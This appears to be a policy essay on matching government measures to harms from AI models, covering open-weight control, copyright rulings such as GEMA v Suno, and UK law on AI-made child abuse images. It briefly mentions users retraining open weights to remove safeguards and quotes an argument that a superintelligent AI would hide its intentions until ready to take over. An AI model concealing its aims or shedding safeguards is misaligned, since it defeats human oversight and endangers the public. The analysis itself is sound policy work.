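# Matching government action to the harm an AI model does, from copyright infringement to dangerous capability

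## What would a response in proportion to harm look like?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models cause harms that differ widely in kind and severity. A model may reproduce a songwriter's lyrics without payment, generate sexual images of children, or help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Governments can respond by letting the songwriter sue, ordering a website to delete a file, fining a company, or sending people to prison. Here, a response is proportionate when its force matches the severity of the harm.

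Few people object in principle to responding in proportion to harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, governments commissioned the work so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of each risk. But the report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't specify what such action would be.

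### Weights, and who holds them

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a picture. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these strengths by running an enormous number of examples through the network and adjusting the connections when the output is wrong. The resulting numbers, called weights, determine what the model does. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs about as much as copying any other large file.

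Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so it matters who has them. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, keeps the weights on its own or a partner's computers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most such releases leave out the training data and the training code.

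A government that wants to stop a closed model has to deal with one company. That company can watch how people use the model, block accounts, repair faults or, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), withdraw the model from distribution. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's closed models, which meant the company needed a licence before sending them abroad or disclosing them to foreigners. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Anthropic had no way to block only foreign users in real time, so it removed public access to both models everywhere.

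Nothing comparable can happen to weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such a release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Users can retrain it to remove the safeguards that stop it from giving harmful help, and one person who does so can pass the altered copy to everyone else. Users also don't have to install any fix the developer issues.

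Some control remains after a model's weights are released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the model. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though a determined one can find a copy elsewhere. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, so they expect misuse of these models to come mainly from people with resources.

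### What a law can forbid

"Banning a model" can mean several things, because a law forbids acts by people and companies, and at least six separate acts bring a model into the world and put it to work:

- training it, which for a large model takes weeks or months and a great many specialised chips;
- possessing a copy of the weights;
- publishing the weights;
- hosting them for others to download;
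- giving access, by running the model on one's own servers for other people;
- using it, and doing something with the output.

With a closed model, the developer and its partners do nearly everything on this list except use the model. Once a model's weights are open, an unknown number of people in an unknown number of countries have copies, and any of them can start hosting the model or giving others access.

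How much harmless activity a law restricts depends on which act it regulates. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for American lawmakers, trace the chain from chip makers through cloud companies and model developers to end users, and warn that interventions are blunter the further upstream they fall. A ban on training a model keeps it from doctors as well as fraudsters, while a ban on fraud lets doctors use the model but requires the police to catch each fraudster. The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates uses, with four tiers of risk that Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads as proportionality in practice.

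### The measures, from mild to severe

Governments can draw on eight broad kinds of measure. The table puts them in rough order of force.

| Measure | What it involves | Effect on weights already public |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The developer must publish test results or report incidents | Warns people; the copies stay where they are |
| Damages | A court orders the wrongdoer to pay the victim | Reaches the developer and any user the victim can identify |
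| Takedown | A hosting service removes material after a notice or an order | Closes the easiest source; private copies remain |
| Fine | The wrongdoer pays the state | Punishes the release; the copies remain |
| Recall | The developer must withdraw or repair the model | Ends official downloads only |
| Licensing | Nobody may train or release a model without permission | Too late for this model, in time for the next |
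| Criminal ban | Making, sharing or holding the model becomes a crime | Reaches anyone the police can find |
| Action between states | Governments use export controls, sanctions or treaties | Can reach developers and hosts abroad |

The order is only rough, because a ruinous award of damages hurts a company more than having to get a licence it can easily obtain. The labels are also not always accurate. The United States drew up a "voluntary" review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, in August 2026, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is in effect a licensing system. Some proposals combine several measures. The Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would impose daily fines and let a cabinet secretary order corrective action after an incident, according to a summary by the law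 firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

Measures differ in timing as well as in force. Curl and Rozenshtein separate measures that prevent harm, such as licensing and testing before release, from measures that respond to it, such as takedown and incident reports. Liability for damages does some of both, since a company that expects to pay will take more care. Prevention is worth more, they argue, when a harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for anyone to react. But lawmakers must then guess the harm in advance, and because the technology has so many uses, they may well forbid too much. Developers pay for prevention first and pass the cost to customers, whereas under a responsive regime the victims bear the harm and then have to seek compensation. Severity alone therefore cannot determine the choice of measure, since a moderate injury that nobody can undo may call for earlier action than a larger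 loss that money can repair.

### Two established ways to measure a response

European courts already have a test for whether a government has gone too far. UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) sets out the four questions that a British judge must answer when a measure limits a right under the European Convention on Human Rights:

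1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure?
4. In light of all this, and of how severe the consequences are, is the balance between the individual and the community fair?

*An ABC on proportionality* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013) traces the scheme to a 1986 Canadian judgment, *R v Oakes*. It also quotes a fuller wording of the question about less intrusive measures, under which an alternative counts only if it would not unacceptably compromise the aim. For example, a request to delete dangerous weights is less intrusive than a ban, but it does not count as an alternative if nobody complies. Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a close equivalent. Its core requirement, according to the guidelines of the EU's data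 protection supervisor, EDPS (2019), is that a measure's disadvantages not be disproportionate to its aims.

Eugene Shvidler's case shows how severe a measure the proportionality test can allow against a person who has broken no law. The British government froze his assets worldwide to put pressure on Russia, without alleging any offence, and both the High Court and the Court of Appeal dismissed his challenge. A developer who released a model lawfully and in good faith could therefore not count on innocence as a complete defence. For a ban on an open-weight model, rational connection would be the difficult part of the test, because the government would have to show that the ban would still reduce the harm if copies survived abroad.

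A judge can use the test to find that a measure is too harsh, but not to choose among milder ones. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives regulators a way to choose, called the enforcement pyramid. In the book's main example, an inspector first tries persuasion. If the firm does not comply, the inspector sends a warning letter. Continued refusal brings civil penalties, then criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown, and finally the permanent loss of the firm's licence. Most cases end at the base of the pyramid, with persuasion, because the firm can see that harsher measures would follow.

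Ayres and Braithwaite make a good argument for having many levels of response. An agency that can only punish a television station by taking it off the air can almost never do so, because the public would find that absurd for ordinary offences, and the stations know this. Juries, they add, will not convict if they think the sentence is excessive. One of their diagrams shows five increasingly serious offences and only two available punishments. Both punishments are too harsh for the two mildest offences and too lenient for the most serious one, so a firm bold enough to commit the most serious offence may gain from it even if punished. A policy of banning every harmful AI model, or of suing over every one, would have the same problem.

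All the same, the pyramid climbs with defiance. Ayres and Braithwaite want an agency to respond to "the degree of uncooperativeness of the firm", and a later summary, *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, states that enforcement always begins at the bottom. A scale that follows harm behaves differently. A company that stubbornly ignores complaints about copied lyrics would rise to the top of the pyramid and stay low on the scale of harm. A company whose model could help kill thousands of people would meet a forceful response on the first day, however polite its lawyers were. (Regulation that sets its effort by risk is a closer relative. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, list it as a relative newcomer beside the pyramid.)

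Open weights widen the gap between responding to harm and responding to defiance. The pyramid assumes a firm that can still comply, but a developer who has published dangerous weights may cooperate fully and still be unable to get them back. Where someone does retain control, a government could combine the two ideas by setting its starting level according to the severity of the harm and moving up from there if it meets defiance.

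### Pirated songs, contraband, weapons

A proportionate response would treat each harmful model like the thing it most resembles. A model that copies songs would be handled like pirated media, a model built to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) like contraband, and a model that could help cause mass death like a weapon. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, refers to guns, copyright infringement and child pornography in a single passage to support banning models that fail a safety review.

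The comparisons to pirated media, contraband and weapons imply restrictions on different acts, as well as different penalties. The law on pirated media mainly concerns rights holders and the people who copy or distribute their work. Contraband is illegal to possess, whatever the holder intends to do with it. Many governments license some people to make and keep weapons that they forbid to everyone else. So as the harm grows, the law restricts more acts, from publishing to mere possession. This is reasonable, because it reserves the harshest powers for the cases that need them and leaves most users alone.

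The comparisons also obscure a difference in evidence. A court can examine copied lyrics and abuse images that a model has produced, but the comparison to a weapon rests on what a malicious user could do with a model, perhaps before anyone has tried. People may use that same model almost entirely for homework and computer code.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists hacking, child pornography, harassment and terrorism as possible misuses of open-weight models, but he does not assign a different response to each or propose a scale. He describes himself as neutral on open-weight models and focuses on when to act. He argues that the public much prefers reacting to disasters to preparing for them, so campaigners should press for action in advance only where waiting for a first "foreshock" would be too late.

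Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks criminal hacking does not, because it would cause billions of dollars in damage and governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism is a harder case. Alexander observes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state biological attacks is zero, and he expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An early attack that killed two people would then serve as the warning. He grants the strongest objection, that attempts are so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no small attack before a large one.

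The response he expects after the warning is hardly proportionate. Once someone kills two people with an AI-assisted anthrax mailing, he writes, "the government will go into panic mode and ban everything". He presents this as a forecast, not an ideal, but it suggests that the force of a response may depend more on how shocking an event is than on how many people it kills. His case for waiting also depends on what a late ban can achieve. It could stop the release of stronger models, which is most of what he needs if the danger grows gradually, but the weights used in the first attack would still be in circulation.

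### One model, three harms

Imagine that a company of thirty people publishes the weights of a model for text and pictures, and 50,000 people download them in the first month.

Suppose first that the model recites the lyrics of 200 songs on request. Money can make up for the licence fees the songwriters lose, so damages would be proportionate, perhaps with a takedown until the company has trained a version that no longer recites the lyrics. Imprisoning the 50,000 people would fail the proportionality test, since less intrusive measures would achieve the aim.

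If the company had built the model to produce CSAM, there would be no legitimate use to weigh against the harm, and damages would be a grossly inadequate response. A government would go straight to criminal penalties for those who trained, published or knowingly kept the model, and would order every host to delete it.

Finally, suppose the model is an ordinary assistant, and testers find it can guide a beginner through making a contagious pathogen. Nobody has been harmed yet. If one downloader in a million would attempt an attack, the chance that the 50,000 downloaders include such a person is about one in twenty. If an attempt succeeds one time in a hundred and the outbreak kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 50 deaths, though the most likely toll by far is zero. These numbers are invented, and changing any of them by a factor of ten changes the answer by the same factor. The severity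 of the possible harm suggests treating the model like a weapon. A threat of damages would do little, because a company of thirty people could never pay for an epidemic. A licensing authority could have refused permission before the company released the weights. A month after release, the police would have to look for 50,000 copies, nearly all of them held by people who wanted help with ordinary tasks such as homework.

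## What happens when a model infringes copyright?

Copyright owners make two main claims against AI developers. The first is that the developer copied protected works to train the model. To train on a book, a company has to download or scan it, convert it and store it, and each step makes a copy. The second is that the finished weights contain copies. Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of copyright infringement in light of generative AI* (2026) treats these as separate claims, alongside a third about infringing outputs. Those outputs are often the evidence for what is in the weights.

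A model could become something like contraband only if its weights contain a copy of a copyrighted work, such as a song. Everyone who saves the file would then make another copy, so a hosting site, a business that runs the model and perhaps a hobbyist would infringe as well as the developer. If only the training infringed, the wrong is over by the time the developer releases the model, and the developer can pay for it.

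The second claim depends on memorisation. Training mostly teaches a model general patterns, such as which words tend to rhyme. But when a song appears many times in the training data, the weights can store its particular words or notes, and the right prompt then makes the model reproduce them almost exactly. Nobody can locate the song in the model file, because it is spread across many weights that the model also uses for other things. Courts have had to decide whether a song stored this way counts as a copy.

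### Two rulings in one week

The English High Court ruled first, on 4 November 2025. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training at the end of the trial because the training had probably happened in the United States. That left a claim of secondary infringement. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that this kind of claim targets people who deal in infringing goods. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were infringing goods and that Stability had imported them by letting people in Britain download them.

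The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted much of this. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she held that the downloads were imports, and that Stability knew or had reason to know the relevant facts if the weights were an infringing copy. But she held that the weights were not an infringing copy. The training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less, so the weights could not hold all the images. She also drew on an earlier case about copied video games, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the game's data. She concluded that the weights had "never contained or stored an infringing copy".

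A week later the Regional Court in Munich ruled the other way. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics of well-known German songs when asked simple questions. OpenAI argued, much as Stability had, that its models learn patterns and do not store their training data. The judges saw no need to settle how memorisation works. It was enough that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model", as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) translates the ruling. European law defines reproduction very broadly, and a copy counts even if people need a machine to perceive it.

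OpenAI also relied on the text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied the exception to the copies a developer makes while preparing its training data, but not to lyrics that end up in the model, because keeping a whole song is no longer analysis.

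As Taylor Wessing notes, the difference between London and Munich is mainly one of proof. Smith accepted that models can memorise, but Getty had not alleged or proved that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of the photographs in the case, whereas GEMA could show the judges the lyrics. The courts also asked different questions. Smith asked what the model file had ever contained, while the Munich judges asked what a user could get out of it. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the Munich approach stretches "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope, and the copyright blog TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* disputes that a model "stores" anything in the relevant sense.

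Both rulings are being appealed. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, and the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) records her view that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the meaning of "infringing copy". The Court of Appeal hearing was set for November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. That same month, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini models. That opinion concerns outputs and would not settle whether the weights are a copy.

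### Six songs in a music generator

The Munich court returned to the question in *GEMA v Suno*. Suno is an American company whose model turns a written request into a finished song. GEMA's staff typed in the original lyrics of a song, its title and a style such as "70s, Disco", with no instructions about melody or harmony. The model produced recordings with the recognisable music of "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and four other songs. In its judgment of 31 July 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) reasoned that the melodies must have come from the model's weights, because lyrics do not determine a melody.

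Suno replied that GEMA had provoked the result by trying 338 times, including 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". The judges answered that repeating an identical prompt does not change the weights or steer the model. This is correct, though submitting only the clearest match from many attempts makes a coincidental match more likely. Coincidence is still a poor explanation, especially for "Rasputin", which took eight attempts, and "Mambo No. 5", which took four.

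Suno also argued that its weights were too small to store even one per cent of the training data. A similar calculation had influenced the court in London, but the Munich judges rejected it because the weights only had to hold six songs. They were right, since a model too small to store all its training data can still store some of it. On the form of storage, the judges pointed out that an MP3 file also discards much of the original sound and is still a copy, and that some image files spread a picture's information throughout the file.

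The court ordered Suno to stop storing the six works in a model's parameters in Germany and to stop offering such a model there. It also forbade Suno to copy the works for training in the United States, because it found that this was not fair use under American law. Each breach is punishable by a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention. Suno must disclose what it earned from some of the songs and pay damages, the amount of which has not yet been set, according to DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026). The judgment is not final, but GEMA can enforce the main orders in the meantime if it puts up €150,000 as security for each.

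Even on the Munich view, the law does little to stop people having a model that has memorised a song. The order binds only Suno, and copyright law places few limits on simply having a copy. British law covers possession of an infringing copy only in the course of a business, and only by someone who knows or has reason to believe that it infringes. German law allows some private copying, though not from an obviously unlawful source. A hobbyist with a music model on a laptop would therefore have respectable defences in either country. A company selling access to the same model would have far fewer. If Getty wins its appeal, Smith's finding that a download is an import could also expose British businesses that downloaded Stable Diffusion to liability.

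### The American cases

American judges have focused on training and the defence of fair use. To assess that defence, a court considers the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on the defence within two days of each other.

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use because it was so transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose. He also held that buying printed books and scanning them was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not proved any harm to their market, but he warned that such training would be illegal in many circumstances.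 According to Taylor Wessing, the authors' expert could not get any of Meta's Llama models to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from their books.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing legal database. The court held that this was not fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use remains open. ROSS had already closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. A claim for damages can therefore close a small company as permanently as a ban would, years before a court decides the case.

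Whether weights are copies is less settled in the United States. When the authors argued that Llama was itself an adaptation of their books, Chhabria imagined laying the model beside a book by the comedian Sarah Silverman and asking whether the two were similar, and said, "That makes my head explode". *The rare bug is an existential threat*, a post on a copyright blog, contrasts this remark with later work by the law professor Mark Lemley and co-authors, who argue that a model which memorises a substantial part of a work nearly verbatim may itself be an infringing copy.

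*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest models do not memorise most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. So the same model file could be an infringing copy of some books but not of most others.

### What Anthropic paid

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) puts the library at over 7 million books. The danger for the company was statutory damages, which American law lets owners who registered their works in time claim without proving any loss. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

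Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that a court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and that it covers roughly 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. The library was much larger than this because it included duplicates and works without a timely registration. Anthropic paid around four times the statutory minimum for the books covered, which is about $360 million, and two per cent of the maximum for wilful infringement, which is about $72 billion.

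Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, but it did not have to destroy any models. That fits Alsup's ruling that the training was lawful but the piracy was not.

### Takedown, damages and injunctions

The mildest and quickest remedy is a takedown notice, which doesn't require a judge. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a hosting service avoids liability for what its users upload if it promptly removes material after a valid notice from the copyright owner. The uploader can object, and the service then restores the file after ten to fourteen working days unless the owner sues. Takedown suits a pirated film because the whole file infringes, but taking down a model over one song would also remove everything else the model can do. The notice would also be valid only if the model's weights contain a copy of the song, which is the hardest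 legal question.

In March 2023, Meta used a takedown request to have GitHub remove a program that downloaded leaked weights of its first Llama model, but people kept sharing the weights directly with each other.

A more precise remedy is for the operator of a closed model to filter its inputs and outputs. Suno told the Munich court that it had introduced filters against copyrighted lyrics and a procedure for reporting infringing songs. GEMA objected, correctly, that filters leave the memorised work in the weights. But a song that the model never outputs does its composer little harm, and on a closed service a reliable filter together with payment for past use might repair most of the damage. With open weights, anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out.

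Statutory damages are flexible for a single work, since the maximum is 200 times the minimum, but much less so for a training set, because the total grows with the number of works whether or not anyone lost a sale. A million registered books would cost at least $750 million even if the model never reproduced a line. A remedy designed for someone who copies a few films can therefore ruin an AI company over a harm that is slight for each author. German damages are closer to compensation. They are usually based on the owner's loss, the infringer's profit or the price of a licence, which is why GEMA wanted to know what Suno had earned.

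An injunction is harsher than an order to pay, because it stops the conduct. Suno argued that under American law money would be an adequate remedy, and that an injunction would restrict its users' freedom of information and artistic expression. Munich Regional Court I replied that other companies could still offer non-infringing models, and that Suno could avoid the injunction by taking a licence.

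This is a good answer in Suno's case because GEMA has offered a licence for AI developers since September 2024, and German law requires collecting societies to license on reasonable terms. It would be a poor answer if the copyright owner refused to license at any price or demanded a large share of the company's revenue for one chorus.

An injunction is also difficult to obey exactly. Engineers cannot reliably remove one song from a model's weights, and Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* considers filters, licences and retraining as ways for OpenAI to comply. A filter would not satisfy an order against storage. Moving the weights abroad might, because Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order against OpenAI as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. Suno said late in its own case that it no longer kept any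 weights on German servers. The judges refused to consider this, and added that a statement could not replace a binding promise backed by a penalty. The separate order against offering the model to people in Germany has more effect, because moving the weights abroad does not get around it.

### Could a court order a model deleted?

Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, and also of the plates, moulds, film negatives and "other articles" used to reproduce them. Congress had printing works and record factories in mind, but a model that can reproduce a novel on request is arguably such an article, even if its weights are not a copy. *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models on this basis when it sued in December 2023. Under the statute a court "may" order destruction, so a judge can always decline.

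German copyright law also provides for destruction, but not where it would be disproportionate, and judges must consider the legitimate interests of third parties. The EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property requires a similar weighing. GEMA did not ask for destruction in the Suno case, so the judges did not have to apply the rule.

The clearest precedents for deleting models come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data by deception, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models trained on its users' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 the dieting company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data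 it had collected about children under 13 without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete models built on images of its shoppers, and to tell other companies that held them to do the same.

Lawyers call it algorithmic disgorgement when a company has to give up what it built with data it should not have had, just as a fraudster has to give up the profits of a fraud.

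The FTC orders show that a government can require deletion, but they are weak support for deleting a large general-purpose model. They rest on consumer and privacy law, and most were settlements, so no judge had to decide whether deletion went too far. The models were narrow tools, and the disputed data was a main part of their training data, whereas Suno's six songs were among millions of recordings.

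That difference in scale is the best argument that deletion would be disproportionate. Suno had more than 10 million users by May 2024, and presumably nearly all of them wanted something other than a copy of "Rasputin". Deleting its model would destroy what the model had learned from every other recording, including any that Suno was free to use. The threat of deletion would also give each copyright owner great bargaining power, because a developer would pay far more than one song is worth to save a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The test from the first section is whether a less intrusive measure would do, so deletion should fail it whenever a filter and a payment would give the owner nearly everything that deletion would.

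The objection to relying on damages alone is that they become a price for infringing. In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways to protect a right. A property rule requires anyone who wants the thing to get the owner's consent first, while a liability rule lets anyone take it and pay what a court later decides it was worth. If courts never go beyond damages, copyright owners have only a liability rule against AI developers. A novelist who objects to AI on principle cannot refuse the use of their work, and a developer who expects to earn more than the damages will go ahead. The gap between Anthropic's library and the 482,000 books in the settlement suggests that many owners will also never collect.

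Damages of $3,000 a book are enough to stop companies from pirating books they could have bought, but may not be enough to make them ask authors for permission. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could lawfully have bought a second-hand copy for perhaps $15 and scanned it, so piracy cost it about 200 times as much as obeying the law. But if the law required an author's permission, the relevant comparison would be with the price of a licence. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a three-year training deal worth $5,000 per title, split between author and publisher, which is more than the $3,000 in damages.

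The case for deletion is therefore strongest against a developer that knowingly built a model mainly from works it had no right to use, and that refuses to license them or retrain. For a general-purpose model that has memorised a few songs, retiring the model on a timetable achieves most of what deletion would, with much less disruption to users. The music industry already negotiates for this. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* describes deals between record labels and the music generators Suno and Udio under which new, licensed models replace the old ones. A court could achieve nearly the same result by delaying the start of an injunction, though the Munich judges refused OpenAI a grace period, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI loses German copyright lawsuit over song lyrics reproduction*.

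Retiring a model has less effect once its weights are public. In December 2025 Smith declined to attach a warning of criminal-style penalties to her order against Stability, partly because the company had retired every version of the model in the case. But people had been downloading Stable Diffusion for years, and their copies still worked. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that openness should not excuse a developer from rules that bind its closed competitors. If courts withheld deletion orders just because copies had already spread, developers could escape the harshest remedy by publishing their weights. A court can still make the developer pay, and can forbid it to keep distributing the model or to build the next one from the same files.

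## What happens when a model produces illegal images or instructions?

Merely having an infringing copy usually brings no liability under copyright law, but possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is itself a crime. In England the maximum sentence is five years for possessing an indecent photograph of a child and ten for making or distributing one. American federal law allows up to ten years for possession, or twenty if the child was under 12, and requires at least five years for distribution.

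Intermediaries also have stricter duties for CSAM than for copyright. A hosting service that removes a file after a copyright notice may have to restore it if the uploader objects. An American service that learns of apparent CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the national clearing house, and can be fined hundreds of thousands of dollars if it knowingly fails to do so. Nobody, including the person shown, can make an abuse image lawful by licensing it, as a songwriter can with a copy of a song.

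The US Supreme Court explained this severity in *New York v Ferber* (1982): making the material harms a child, its circulation prolongs the harm, and its sale gives producers a reason to make more. In *Osborne v Ohio* (1990) the court let states punish possession as well, to reduce demand. But these reasons depend on a real child being involved, and in *Ashcroft v Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child and were not legally obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge under that law against a man accused of making such images with Stable Diffusion, because an older precedent protects having obscene material in one's own home. The other charges stood, and the government appealed the dismissal.

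Since the 1990s, British law has treated a "pseudo-photograph" of child abuse, a made-up image that looks like a photograph, much like a real one. The UK government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives several reasons to apply this to AI. Offenders make images of real children, including past victims and children they know, and use them for grooming and blackmail. Large numbers of fakes may also make it harder to identify children who need rescuing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet calls this a 26,385 per cent rise, which implies the charity found 13 the year before.

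### A file with no picture in it

An image model can produce CSAM without having been trained on any. It learns what children look like from some pictures and what sex looks like from others, and combines the two, much as it can draw an astronaut on a horse. Some models' training data did include abuse images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed ones in LAION-5B, an index of over five billion pictures that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. But so few pictures among billions are unlikely to be the main source of the ability.

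A model is hard to classify legally. Gorwa and Veale (2024) point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that a model is both content and a tool, because it may contain material memorised in training and people can use it to do things that no picture or text can do. CSAM law deals with content, so it applies much more easily to the images a model produces than to the model itself.

Read literally, the law could also cover image models themselves. Both British and American law count stored data as an image if the data is "capable of conversion" into one. Legislators had in mind ordinary image files, which a computer decodes into pictures, but a computer can also turn a model's weights into an indecent picture, given the right prompt. On that reading, nearly everyone who has downloaded a capable image model possesses CSAM, which would be absurd. The British government does not read its law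 that way, and the factsheet describes even models that offenders have specially adapted as "not currently illegal".

Memorisation raises a more serious difficulty. The Munich court held that a model contains a song if a simple prompt can make the model reproduce it. If a criminal court reasoned the same way about a model that had memorised one abuse photograph, everyone with a copy of the weights would possess the photograph. They could plead ignorance at first, but not once the discovery was in the news. The question of what a model contains could then decide who goes to prison, rather than who pays whom as in copyright. A legislature that wants to act against harmful models therefore has good reason to write a separate offence about tools rather than change the definition of an image.

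### The British offence

Offenders commonly start from a mainstream model and train it further on abuse images or on photographs of one child. Some sell the resulting models. The factsheet mentions an anonymous webpage that linked to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* targets this trade by making it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation, and to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers a complete model, a small add-on file that changes how a model behaves, and a website that runs either. The maximum sentence is five years, half the maximum for making an image. Company directors are liable if they consented to the offence or connived at it,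 and the offence also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad.

Prosecutors have to show that somebody made or adapted the file for this use but, unusually, not that the person holding it knew. Instead the accused must prove that they did not know and had no cause to suspect, or that the file arrived unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. In the Getty case, by contrast, the copyright owner had to show that Stability knew or had reason to believe that it was dealing in infringing copies. Putting the burden on the accused seems fair when the file carries a victim's name. It seems less fair to hobbyists, who often blend several downloaded models into one and may not know what went into each.

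A hosting service commits no offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly after finding out. This resembles the takedown rule in copyright law, except that the penalty for ignoring a notice is criminal.

A ban on making illegal images also applies to people trying to prevent them. A developer who tests safeguards by trying to make a model produce CSAM commits a crime if the model does so. The Act therefore contains defences for the police, the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom. It also lets a minister authorise other organisations to hold image generators for purposes such as testing, but an academic without authorisation could still be prosecuted. Today's Family Lawyer reports that authorised testers will also be able to check protections against extreme pornography and sexual images made without consent.

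Ministers have promised that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Section 72 does not exempt them, so the promise depends on the words "for use for". On the natural reading, which a court will have to confirm, a company that releases a general image model has not made it for misuse, even though it knows that a few customers will misuse it. The offence did not take effect when the Act became law, and in late August 2026 the official text still marked it as "prospective", meaning that no one could yet commit it.

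### Sexual images of adults

Most sexual deepfakes show adult women. The law has to be more careful here, because a sexual picture of an adult is usually legal if that person agreed to it, just as copying a copyrighted work is legal with a licence.

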